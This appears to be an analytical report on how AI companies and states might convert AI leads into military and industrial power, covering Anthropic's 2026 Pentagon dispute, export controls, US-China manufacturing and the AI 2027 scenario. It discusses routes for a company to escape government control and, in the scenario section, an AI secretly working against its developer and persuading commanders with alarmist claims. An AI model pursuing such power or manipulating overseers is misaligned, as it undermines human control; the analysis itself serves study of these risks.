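The easiest way for an AI company to acquire military power is to work with a government that already has an army. The company sells access to its models, the armed forces build them into their planning, and the company gains bargaining power because the armed forces would need time to replace it.

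Anthropic got quite far as a military supplier. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company passed an 18-month vetting process for work on top-secret projects, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received Pentagon contracts at about the same time, according to AFN's *Минобороны США выделило $200 млн американским ИИ-стартапам*.

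None of this gave Anthropic control of a weapon. Its contract terms let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce those two limits and could not directly see how the military used the model.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

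In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions on Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

When Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February 2026, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors, who would never hold a veto over it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. He gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from military work, or might force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry. The judge later observed that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and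 the other as essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told defence contractors to stop doing business with it. The United States attacked Iran the next day. The Pentagon then gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, which shows that it could not replace Claude immediately. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes Anthropic's complaint that it had to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while other contractors were banned from using it.

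Courts have disagreed about whether the designation was legal. In August the California judge ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, though the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. The ruling had little practical effect, and the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports that a senior official said the designation still stood.

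In September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a broader law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", according to Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The majority thought that training Claude to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulation even if the company had no bad motive. The dissenting judge warned that this reasoning would let the government punish any contractor that enforced contract terms the government disliked.

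*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The full court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. The article cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the president's administration.

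The dispute shows the limits of a supplier's power over a government. Anthropic could refuse to sell on the Pentagon's terms, but it could not decide how American forces fought. Some people think even the power to refuse is too much. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the America First Policy Institute objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of its technology. Seventeen former national security officials argue instead that excluding Anthropic weakens the country. In a court filing described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they cite the Pentagon's continued interest in Claude Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities.

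Both concerns would be greater if one company's AI were far ahead of the rest. Hegseth could threaten to go elsewhere because other companies had models that were good enough. A company with the only superintelligence could demand much more, but the government would also have a much stronger reason to take control of it.

### Buying or contracting manufacturers

A company that wanted its own weapons would have to raise money, buy factories or hire manufacturers, obtain parts and explosives, get licences, and find people or robots to operate the weapons. Money would help most at the start.

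Governments control several of the later steps. US law forbids making or owning anti-aircraft missiles without government authority, and every state bans unauthorised private armies in some form. The US Army owns the country's only plant for making the explosive RDX, at Holston, so a company that could assemble many drones might still be unable to arm them.

The arms industry is also evidence that owning weapons factories does not make a company a military power. Lockheed Martin makes all the newest Patriot interceptors, but it does not decide where they go or when to fire them. If it tried to keep them, the government could stop paying, take over the plant or arrest its managers.

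Anduril combines design and manufacturing more closely than most AI companies do. It develops military software, drones and missiles, and has a partnership with OpenAI to bring AI into national security work. But it depends on government orders, and its production is still small for a major war. Anduril expects to deliver 1,000 low-cost cruise missiles in 2027. Even if each one hit a different target, they would last about three days at the average pace of the American air campaign against Iran.

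SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, is the closest thing to an AI company with heavy industry. It builds rockets and satellites as well as AI models, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, also runs Tesla, which makes cars and is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus. Building rockets and cars takes many of the same skills as building missiles and robots. But the rockets and cars aren't weapons, and SpaceX needs government licences for its launches and radio frequencies.

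Civilian robots might be an easier way to build up industry, because a company can buy them without a weapons licence. Binder notes that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500 and that Tesla reportedly hopes to make Optimus for $20,000. At Tesla's target price, a million robots would cost $20 billion, which a leading AI company could probably raise. But the robot maker Figure reportedly produces 55 a week, and at that rate a million would take about 350 years. An AI company would first have to pay for new factories, and their construction would be visible to everyone.

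### Trading AI labour for control of industry

An AI company could also sell factory owners the AI to run their factories. It might take payment in shares or goods and use these to build its own factories.

How much an AI company gained would depend on competition. Forethought imagines an American superintelligence showing workers in German factories how to build better robots. If only one company could supply such an AI, it might keep most of the profits, but if several could, they would undercut one another and the German manufacturers might keep most of the profits. In either case, the factories would be in Germany, where the government could tax, regulate or seize them.

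In an appendix to the same essay, Davidson explains how one company might outgrow the rest of the world. He considers this unlikely but "strikingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might get one by being the first to automate AI research, then keep it by buying most of the world's computing power and lobbying for favourable regulation. Once its AI did nearly all of the world's most valuable cognitive work, the company would need more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories, machines and buildings.

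Davidson puts the world's existing productive capital at about $400 trillion, so the company could not buy half of it. Even spending $1 trillion a year, which he says is more than the US government spends on physical capital, would fall far short. The company would have to start with less and multiply it before another company caught up in AI. He generously assumes that it acquires $1 trillion of capital and then has nine months. The table compares his monthly doubling with two slower rates, keeping the rest of the world's capital at $400 trillion.

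| Doubling time | Company's capital after nine months | Time to reach $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 8.6 months |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 2.2 years |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

Only monthly doubling is fast enough, and Davidson estimates that doubling would take about a year just after AGI, so he bet against it. He later came to think fast enough growth was more plausible, because the comparison should start from the much more capable AI that might exist after AI had rapidly improved its own software. A company would have one advantage over a country, because it could stop its own staff from selling its technology more easily than a country could stop all of its competing firms from doing so.

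Daniel Kokotajlo is more optimistic about the company's chances. He thinks it could sell some products and spend the money on raw materials and human labour to build new industrial technology that could expand without outside help. The company would keep its best AI and machines for itself, so others could not use the money it paid them to buy the means to catch up. Eventually its industry would be larger than everyone else's combined, and it would no longer need their money.

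Davidson's main objection is that existing companies would bargain. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that produce the most advanced chips. Suppose ASML and the leading AI company could together earn $100 billion a year for ten years, and the AI company offers ASML 20 percent, or $200 billion in total. Suppose also that a second AI company will be able to do the same work in six months, and that competition between the two would raise ASML's share to 60 percent. ASML could then earn $570 billion by waiting.

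Kokotajlo replied that a company with superintelligence could get around ASML by buying it, stealing its data, or paying its suppliers to help build equivalent machines in less than six months. Davidson thought this would take longer, because ASML's factories contain many years' worth of its suppliers' output and some of its knowledge exists only in its engineers' heads. He agreed that the objection would be much weaker if the leader could keep everyone else from developing superintelligence for years, because ASML would then have nobody else to deal with.

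In an extreme version of this scenario, superintelligence designs and builds tiny self-replicating machines within three months. Kokotajlo puts the chance of this between 5 and 50 percent, and Davidson agrees that it is above 5 percent. The scenario requires a monopoly that did not exist in 2026 and industrial growth about 12 times faster than Davidson's usual estimate. Without both, the company would probably become very rich and own a lot of industry but still depend on other companies and governments.

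### Influence over forces that already exist

A company that could influence an existing army would not need its own. SpaceX has shown a limited form of this influence. Ukrainian forces rely on its Starlink satellites for communications, and in 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on Russian warships. The refusal affected a military operation, but SpaceX could only withhold a service, not command Ukraine's army.

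Anthropic could not do even that with the version of Claude it supplied to the Pentagon. The government first justified designating Anthropic a supply chain risk partly by claiming that the company kept access to the model after delivering it, then dropped the claim. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court still thought the designation was justified because Anthropic had trained the model and could, in theory, supply updates that changed it.

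Today people check an AI's suggestions before acting on them. A company's influence would grow if armed forces let its AI make more decisions, particularly if nobody could tell whether the AI's advice favoured the company. It would grow further if autonomous weapons replaced soldiers, who can refuse an unlawful order. Forethought warns that a small group could gain unprecedented control over a country if the AIs running the country's government and economy obeyed the group.

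A government can reduce the danger by using several suppliers, running models on its own computers, testing updates before installing them, and keeping people in command of weapons. These precautions would work less well against a superintelligence, because the government might need an equally capable AI to check it.

### How a government could stop a company

The US government showed in June 2026 how quickly it could interrupt an AI company's business. On 12 June, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in time, so it cut off all its customers.

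Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards, but said the letter gave no specifics. It argued that the technique had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. This is only one side's account of a security decision. The company disagreed with the order but obeyed it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier AI in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

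The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that exporting the models no longer required a licence, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them. The contracting news site GovConWire reports that the company also committed to giving the government access to models before release.

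The order was effective against sales, but a company seeking power of its own might not need to sell its best AI. As Anthropic describes it, the order did not stop American employees from using the models. A company could keep a model secret and use it to design weapons or improve its own software. Access to models before release would not reveal one the company never planned to release. Inspectors inside the company would have a better chance of finding it.

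Governments also control things the AI needs to run. A large data centre uses as much electricity as a city and cannot be moved, so a government can find it and cut off its power. Very few manufacturers make advanced chips, so a government could also stop new supplies, although the company could go on using the chips it had. As a last resort, the government could send in police or soldiers. The company could copy the AI abroad in only hours, but it would need another data centre there, and the new host government could make demands of its own.

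The strongest argument that these controls might fail is political. A government may hesitate to shut down an AI that its hospitals, banks and armed forces depend on, and Davidson expects a company seeking a monopoly to encourage that dependence. Courts can also restrain a government, as the California ruling did, but judges may give the government more freedom in wartime. When the appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation in April, it weighed the financial harm to one company against interfering with military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

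### What outsiders could see

The routes to military power that need the most production would be the easiest to notice, because factories, power stations and large orders for explosives are hard to hide and would take months or years to become useful. A route that relied on better AI could leave much less evidence.

| Route | What it mainly depends on | How visible it would be |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying a government | Design | Contracts are often public, but classified uses are not |
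| Buying or contracting manufacturers | Production | Very visible, through factories, licences and purchases of materials |
| Trading AI labour for industry | Design at first, then production | Early deals could look like normal business; later construction would be obvious |
| Influence over existing forces | Design, and the forces' dependence on it | Possibly invisible until the company used it |

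Of these routes, only supplying a government looks likely to give an AI company much military influence in the next few years, and the government would keep control of the weapons. A company with superintelligence might achieve more through trade or by influencing existing forces. By the time it started building factories on a large scale, it could already have enough bargaining power to make a government reluctant to stop it.

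## The United States, China and smaller states compared

A government that took over its leading AI company would gain the models and the engineers, but it would still have to find factories at home or in allied countries. The United States and China differ much more in their factories than in their AI.

### The two countries side by side

Factory robots allow the most consistent comparison, because the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, counts them every year. Popa (2026) reports in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* that factories worldwide installed 603,000 industrial robots in 2025, of which 354,000, or 59 percent, went to China. American factories installed about 38,000, according to the IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026).

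A year earlier, in 2024, China had installed 295,000 robots, according to IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025), and the United States 34,200, according to Control Design's *US lags behind China in factory robot deployment* (2025). China's installations therefore rose from 8.6 to 9.3 times the American number in one year. The United States has more robots per factory worker than China, according to IFR's *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026).

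| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI models, mid-2026 | In the lead | A few months behind |
| Share of known AI computing power, 2025 | About 75% | About 15% |
| Manufacturing value added, 2024 | $2.9 trillion | $4.7 trillion |
| Factory robots installed, 2025 | 38,000 | 354,000 |
| Factory robots in use, 2024 | 393,700 | 2,027,000 |
| Robots per 10,000 factory workers | 323 | 193 |
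| Share of the world's commercial drones | Very small | About 70–80% |
| Share of the world's rare-earth magnets | Very small | About 90% |
| Share of commercial shipbuilding, 2024 | About 0.1% | Over 50% |
| Artillery shells, early 2026 | 36,000 a month | No reliable public figure |

The model comparison is Scharre's. The computing shares are rough because they come from an Epoch AI survey of large computer clusters that covered only part of the world's total. Value added probably understates China's lead in physical output, because many goods cost less there.

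Munitions are the biggest gap in the evidence. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China's rocket force had about 3,500 missiles, but a long war would depend on how many more China could build each month.

Judging by the robot figures, China has around nine times as many factory workers as the United States. To match American factories in robots per worker, it would need about 1.5 million more robots, which would take a little over four years to install at the 2025 rate. Chinese companies made 195,000 of the robots installed in China in 2025, five times the number installed in American factories. But China bought 45 percent of its new robots from foreign brands, whose sales there grew faster than those of Chinese brands.

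Counts of humanoid robots are less reliable. The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 in 2025, including roughly 5,200 from AgiBot and 4,200 from Unitree, both Chinese. Unitree says it shipped more than 5,500. Either way, the two companies shipped nearly three-quarters of the total. So far this adds little to China's military strength because humanoids can't do much useful work.

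### Motors, batteries and magnets

Drone motors use permanent magnets. The strongest of these contain neodymium, a rare-earth metal, and manufacturers often add small amounts of two other rare earths, dysprosium and terbium, so that the magnets keep working when hot. Rare earths are fairly common in the ground, but China has an advantage in refining them, a polluting process that other countries willingly gave up, and in making the magnets. China also makes over three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion batteries, and many of its motor, battery and drone companies are clustered around Shenzhen.

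The Chinese government has used this position against foreign manufacturers. In October 2024 it imposed sanctions on Skydio, a large American drone maker that had sold drones to Taiwan's fire service. Skydio lost its battery supplier and had to ration customers to one battery per drone.

In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for several rare earths and for magnets that contain them. Its magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for a week because it had run short of magnets. China announced wider controls that October, then suspended them for a year after a deal with the United States, but it kept the April licensing requirement.

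Magnets should be easier to replace for drones than for cars. A small FPV drone has perhaps 20 grams of magnets in its four motors, while an electric car may need two kilograms. A million drones therefore need about 20 tonnes. MP Materials, an American company partly owned by the Pentagon, plans to be able to make 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year by the end of the decade. A fifth of that would be enough for 100 million small drones.

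Batteries are heavier and deteriorate in storage, so a country can't stockpile them for long. Motors also need specialised winding machines and people who know how to run them. A government that gave drones priority could probably find enough magnets in an emergency, but it would still have to build much of the industry that turns them into motors.

Using the restrictions also gives other countries a reason to invest in alternatives. After China cut rare-earth shipments to Japan in 2010, Japan reduced its dependence on Chinese supplies from about 90 percent to about 60 percent, but this took more than a decade.

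### American attempts to gain mass

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, launched Replicator, a programme to give American forces thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The forces had received only hundreds by the deadline, according to DefenseScoop (2025). The Washington Times (2025) reports that the exact number is classified.

Replicator had delivered hundreds of systems, not thousands, by August 2025, according to a Congressional Research Service finding reported by Responsible Statecraft. Officials still describe the programme as a success. Hegseth told Congress in June 2025 that it had made "enormous strides". T.S. Allen, who ran the first part of the programme, gave a better defence, saying that thousands more systems were on contract when he left and that drones were "still rolling off the assembly line" (Aviation Today, 2025). A working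 production line would be worth more in a long war than the first few hundred drones. But the programme's purpose was speed, and it missed its deadline even in peacetime.

The Drone Dominance programme is a larger attempt. The War Department describes it as a two-year, $1.1 billion effort to buy cheap one-way attack drones made in the United States. Companies compete in four rounds, called gauntlets, in which military operators fly the drones. According to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*, the original plan was to buy 30,000 drones at $5,000 each from 12 companies in the first round, and 150,000 at $2,300 each from five companies in the last.

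The first round of the Pentagon's plan to buy 300,000 drones fell short. By June 2026 the Pentagon had ordered 20,000 drones from ten companies, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Neros, the company furthest ahead on deliveries, had shipped all 2,400 drones in its order. Ukraine flies 20,000 drone missions in less than two days, and the full 300,000 drones would equal about three weeks of Ukrainian production.

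Part of the problem is that the United States pays more per drone. DefenseScoop (2026) reports a Pentagon estimate that Ukraine pays between $500 and $1,500 for an FPV drone. At those prices, $1.1 billion would buy between 730,000 and 2.2 million drones. The difference comes partly from higher American wages, small orders and a law that bars the military from buying drones with certain Chinese parts. The higher price therefore buys the United States some protection, which Ukraine lacks, against a Chinese embargo.

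The United States doesn't seem to lack drone designs. For the second round of the Drone Dominance Program, 49 companies brought 79 different drones to the qualifying trials, according to UAS Vision's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*. It is less clear how many drones the winners could build. At a hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), a senator said Congress has told the Pentagon to set up a working group to assess the country's capacity to make small drones.

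The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a special operations unit, took over Replicator and now leads work on larger attack drones. The Pentagon also plans to mass-produce the LUCAS, its version of the Shahed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026).

New factories may help more than any single order. In January 2025, Anduril announced that it would spend about $1 billion on Arsenal-1, a plant near Columbus, Ohio. The company planned for the plant to cover five million square feet, employ about 4,000 people within ten years, and eventually produce tens of thousands of military systems a year. These would include uncrewed aircraft far more capable than an FPV drone, so the production numbers aren't comparable with Ukraine's. Anduril's figures are also only goals, and the ammunition plant in Texas shows how far a new factory can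 fall behind its goals.

### Losing the race to AGI and winning the industrial one

Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, his colleague at Forethought, think authoritarian states might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion. In Forethought's January 2026 podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, they discuss whether such a state could lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance.

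China is the obvious candidate for an advantage in production scale because it already has a larger industrial base than the United States. In the first stage of an industrial explosion, when AI directs human workers, the country with more factories and workers has more for AI to improve. China's government can also clear land, approve power stations and order banks to lend without facing years of lawsuits.

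Perhaps the most important difference is how much a government can make people save. China invests about 40 percent of its GDP and the United States a little over 20 percent. Binder calculates that an automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. If growth rises in proportion to the share reinvested, one that reinvested 80 percent would double every 12.5 months.

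Suppose a democracy automates first and reinvests half its output. An authoritarian rival with equally large industry starts a year later and reinvests 80 percent. The rival overtakes the democracy 32 months after the democracy began automating. If the rival had 1.6 times as much industry at the outset, China's current lead in manufacturing, it would never fall behind.

But democracies could choose to reinvest more. At the peak of the Second World War, the United States devoted around 40 percent of its GDP to the war, which required severe limits on consumption. Authoritarian states therefore have a clearer advantage before voters recognise a threat than afterwards. With growth this fast, a year or two of hesitation could still put a democracy at a significant disadvantage.

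The episode also considers why producing twice as much as a rival could mean a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. The figure probably comes from Forethought's observation that countries have historically doubled their output roughly every 30 years. But an economy can be larger without having more advanced technology. The American economy is about eight times as large as Britain's, which is three doublings, yet British technology is not 90 years behind. The claim makes more sense if the larger country produces more because it has better technology and does not share it.

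The record of past growth is less favourable to autocracies. *Researchers find vast gains in productivity after countries democratize* (Dizikes, 2019) describes a study which found that countries that became democratic had about 20 percent more GDP after 25 years than they would have had otherwise, or about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. That figure is an average over many countries, and China shows that an autocracy can innovate. It entered the top ten of the Global Innovation Index in 2025, according to Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025).

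Automation might also weaken the reasons democracies have done better. An educated and healthy population would matter less to production if machines did the work. Binder warns that full automation "could make every state a petrostate", because a government that didn't need its people as taxpayers or soldiers would have less reason to listen to them.

The Soviet Union is a useful test of this argument because it invested heavily for decades and still stagnated. Bad planning was one cause. The economists William Easterly and Stanley Fischer argued in 1995 that another was the difficulty of replacing workers with machines, which meant that each new factory added less to output than the one before. Robots could remove that difficulty, but they would not fix bad planning. Officials could hide bad news from an AI as they did from Soviet planners, and a government that builds factories quickly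 could still build many of the wrong ones.

Davidson and MacAskill's claim is plausible for China, whose advantage doesn't come only from its form of government. It is much less convincing for authoritarian states in general, most of which lack China's factories and engineers.

### Allies, chips and the lag of Chinese models

The United States doesn't have to match China's manufacturing by itself. Together with the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Britain, it accounts for roughly 40 percent of world manufacturing, compared with a little under 30 percent for China. South Korea and Japan build most of the ships that aren't built in China. Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese companies make machines and chips that China can't yet replace.

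Countries outside China installed about 249,000 new robots in 2025, 30 percent fewer than China did. Installations in the European Union fell by 11 percent. The rest of the world still has more robots in use than China, but that would probably change within a few years if China kept installing them at this rate.

An alliance also has to hold together. Davidson considers a hundred people who each control an equal share of the economy. If 51 of them trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join. He thinks a shared ideology, or promises that AI made credible, could prevent such a split. Today's allies have more ordinary worries, such as American tariffs and whether the United States would defend them.

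Davidson thinks manufacturing outside the United States would sustain itself after AGI, because each generation of robots would build the next in the same place. Factories in Germany and Japan would strengthen the US alliance. But if American companies sold their AI to factories in China, or to countries that traded freely with China, they would speed up China's progress.

Chip controls are the allies' best means of slowing China. An AI that runs a factory and the robots in it both need computing power. With about five times as much computing power as China, the United States could run five times as many copies of an equally good AI. But Davidson thinks China could come to make up most of the world economy if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-out.

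The lag of Chinese models looks like weaker protection, because a few months is much less time than it takes to build a large factory, and theft could shorten the lag. When 80,000 Hours asked Daniel Kokotajlo how likely China was to steal the weights of a leading American model (the numbers that make it work), he answered "Quite plausible". Stolen weights would still need chips to run on, so the controls on chips would matter more after a theft than before it.

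Each side can therefore cut off something the other needs. In 2025 American officials linked some loosening of chip controls to China resuming magnet exports. The side that can replace the missing product faster has more leverage. Building a magnet plant takes a few years, whereas China has spent well over a decade trying to make the most advanced chips without foreign machines. That favours the allies in a long contest, although a sudden embargo could hurt their factories first.

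Space is another possible American advantage, since SpaceX launches far more into orbit than all of China's rockets do. Forethought has discussed whether a lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so industry in space could grow enormously. Davidson thinks a country could outgrow the rest of the world if a modest lead on Earth let it seize nearly all of the resources in space, but he is unsure whether a modest lead would be enough. Otherwise, he expects space to help a dominant country keep its position rather than to make a country dominant.

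### Smaller states

Binder thinks a small population would no longer limit a country's military power once its industry was automated. Some small countries have begun to automate. Singapore has 873 industrial robots per 10,000 factory workers, more than four times China's rate, and South Korea has 1,066.

Energy could become the next limit. Singapore has about 735 square kilometres of land and uses about 6.5 gigawatts of electricity on average. Covering all that land with solar panels that produced an average of 20 watts per square metre would yield about 15 gigawatts, a little over twice what the country uses now, so it could double its industry once before it needed nuclear reactors or imported power. In the much larger United Arab Emirates, panels on a tenth of the land would produce eight or nine times the electricity the country uses today, enough for about three doublings of industry.

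Binder argues that many countries have enough raw materials for an enormous industrial base, and that mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even large increases in its cost would hardly slow growth. This is true of the world as a whole and of countries such as Australia. A small state without iron, copper or lithium could buy them cheaply in peacetime, but during a blockade it would need stockpiles, good recycling, or neighbours who kept their borders open.

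Chips are even harder for small states to secure, because none of them can make the most advanced ones without foreign machines. Even Taiwan, which produces most of these chips, depends on Dutch and American equipment and imports nearly all its energy. The Emirates have money, sunlight and oil, but they need American approval to import the best AI chips. A state in that position could automate its industry only as fast as its supplier allowed, and the supplier could stop deliveries once the industry began to look threatening.

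A small state would also have to protect what it built. It could not spread its factories over thousands of kilometres as a large country can, and all its power stations may be within range of a neighbour's cheapest drones. Iran, for example, launched more than 1,400 drones at the Emirates in eight days. Automated factories could make interceptors, but only after they were built.

Catching up would take time too. A state with a fiftieth of its neighbour's industry would need more than five doublings to match it, even if the neighbour's industry did not grow. A small country that was years ahead in AI might do this if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

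Most small states would therefore need a protector, nuclear weapons, or a product that larger countries couldn't do without. Taiwan's chips give the United States a reason to defend it, but also make China want it more. A protector that supplies a small state's chips and air defences can also decide which weapons that state may build and whom it may sell them to. Automation could make up for the state's shortage of people but leave it more dependent on its allies.

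## How AGI scenarios turn an AI lead into weapons

The most detailed scenarios about advanced AI focus on the United States and China and give small states little role. Each starts from a few assumptions, such as how fast AI improves, and traces month by month what might follow. A scenario with so many steps is unlikely to come true in every detail, but it is useful because writing it requires deciding who builds the weapons, where, and how long it takes.

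The best-known scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). The team includes Eli Lifland, who ranks first on a RAND forecasting leaderboard, and the blogger Scott Alexander. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. They wrote a "race" ending first, without aiming for any particular outcome. They then wrote a "slowdown" ending because they also wanted a more hopeful one, so it is better evidence of how things could go well than of how they would go.

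### From an AI lead to factories

In the story, an American company called OpenBrain automates AI research during 2027. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, starts about six months behind, steals one of OpenBrain's models, and is two months behind by October. OpenBrain then finds signs that its newest AI is working against it. In the race ending, the company keeps using that AI, and in the slowdown ending, it builds a safer one.

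In both endings, the United States and China create special economic zones in 2028, where governments waive the usual regulations and AI plans the factories. At first the AI has few robots, so it directs human workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Some of the new factories make consumer goods or weapons, but most make the equipment for more factories.

OpenBrain can afford its first factories because investors value it at $10 trillion. Kokotajlo and Lifland say a fraction of a percent of its shares would pay for them. Half a percent would be worth $50 billion. Alexander, in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), expects governments to help because they would fear falling behind. He imagines an economy growing 50 percent a year with full automation and 25 percent with half-hearted automation. If two countries started level, the fully automated one would produce 73 percent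 more than the other after three years.

The slowdown ending gives the clearest account of the conversion. In it, OpenBrain sets out to convert a tenth of US car factories to robot production. The United States makes about a million cars a month, so these factories might produce 100,000 robots a month if each could make as many robots as it used to make cars. Robots can be much lighter than cars, but they need different parts.

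Alexander's precedent is Willow Run, the bomber factory that Ford built in Michigan during the Second World War. Three years after the government asked for it, the factory was making a bomber an hour. He attributes this speed to almost unlimited money, government support, talented managers and Ford's existing capacity. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a million superintelligences could convert industry about five times faster than people did in the war, which would turn three years into about seven months. Alexander estimates one year, and is sceptical even of that.

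Seven months could be enough to convert one plant, since car companies already refit factories in six to ten months. But OpenBrain's robots would be new designs, whereas Ford was making the B-24, a bomber that had first flown in 1939. OpenBrain's suppliers would also have to convert at the same time. Refits can also fail, as the Texas ammunition plant did, although a superintelligent manager might have caught the problem sooner.

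### A million robots a month

In the race ending, the zones reach a million robots a month by the end of 2028. The slowdown ending gives an earlier date, mid-2028, but that is a projection characters make in February of that year.

Denain and Rivière of Epoch AI thought companies could be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, or 5 to 10 million if everything went very well. *AI 2027* has a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, two years earlier. The gap is smaller than these figures suggest, because Kokotajlo and Lifland count every new kind of robot, including self-driving vehicles and stationary machine tools. If a quarter were humanoids, the zones would be making 3 million of them a year, which is the top of Epoch AI's lower range but still two years early.

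Superintelligent management explains most of the difference in timing. Denain and Rivière assume human managers and allow three years after demand jumps. If AI managers could do the same work five times faster, it would take about seven months. Wartime priority also saves time, because the zones skip permits and offer wages high enough to attract workers from elsewhere. But the evidence for such speed is thin. Kokotajlo and Lifland mention, "with a massive grain of salt", a claim by Nvidia's chief executive that Elon Musk built a huge data centre in about a tenth of the normal time.

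Even well-managed factories would need enough parts. Building a million humanoids a month of the kind Epoch AI describes would take 72 million planetary reducers and 48 million cycloidal ones a year, 24 times current world production of each. Denain and Rivière think a jump in demand could raise output by 10 to 30 times, but not within a year. A million robots a month by the end of 2028 looks plausible only if most of them are vehicles and fixed machines, or if AI designs robots that need far fewer precision gears.

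The zones would also make surprisingly few weapons. Analysts expect Ukraine to make 5 to 6 million drones in 2026, about half the number of robots the zones would make in a year. If a tenth of the zones' robots were weapons, that would be 1.2 million a year, less than a quarter of Ukraine's output. Any military advantage would have to come from what the new weapons could do or how quickly production grew.

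In *AI 2027*, the robot economy would double in about a year if it had to supply itself, and it doubles faster while it can buy from everyone else. Kokotajlo and Lifland support this estimate by comparing a factory's weight with the weight of its yearly output. Tesla's Shanghai factory makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year and probably weighs well under a million tons. The comparison leaves out the steel mills and parts makers, but Binder included them and also estimated a doubling time of about a year.

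The story's last two years need much faster growth. Kokotajlo and Lifland say economic growth speeds up roughly 30-fold (about 1.5 orders of magnitude). The world economy now doubles about every 20 years, so it would then double about every eight months. At that rate, robot output would rise about fourfold between the end of 2028 and early 2030, to nearly 50 million a year. Yet by then the race ending has robots and factories filling the zones and large parts of the ocean. That would take doubling times closer to a few weeks, which the team thinks might eventually be possible. They base this on an analogy with plants and insects, and no existing factory offers evidence for it.

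### What the weapons do in each ending

In the race ending, OpenBrain's AI persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, and promises to provide weapons that can resist them within a few months. Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that the American AI might offer, for example, perhaps a few thousand undersea drones that follow enemy nuclear submarines and wait to attack them all at once, or small autonomous drones that spies could smuggle close to military bases and data centres. Their other examples are software for analysing intelligence, commanding forces and spying.

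None of these depends much on the robot factories. A few thousand undersea drones would be less than 1 percent of one month's output, so the difficulty would be finding every submarine and keeping up with it. The smuggled drones are the most believable item, because Ukraine did something similar in June 2025. It hid more than 100 drones in trucks and used them to attack Russian bomber bases, although people helped to fly them.

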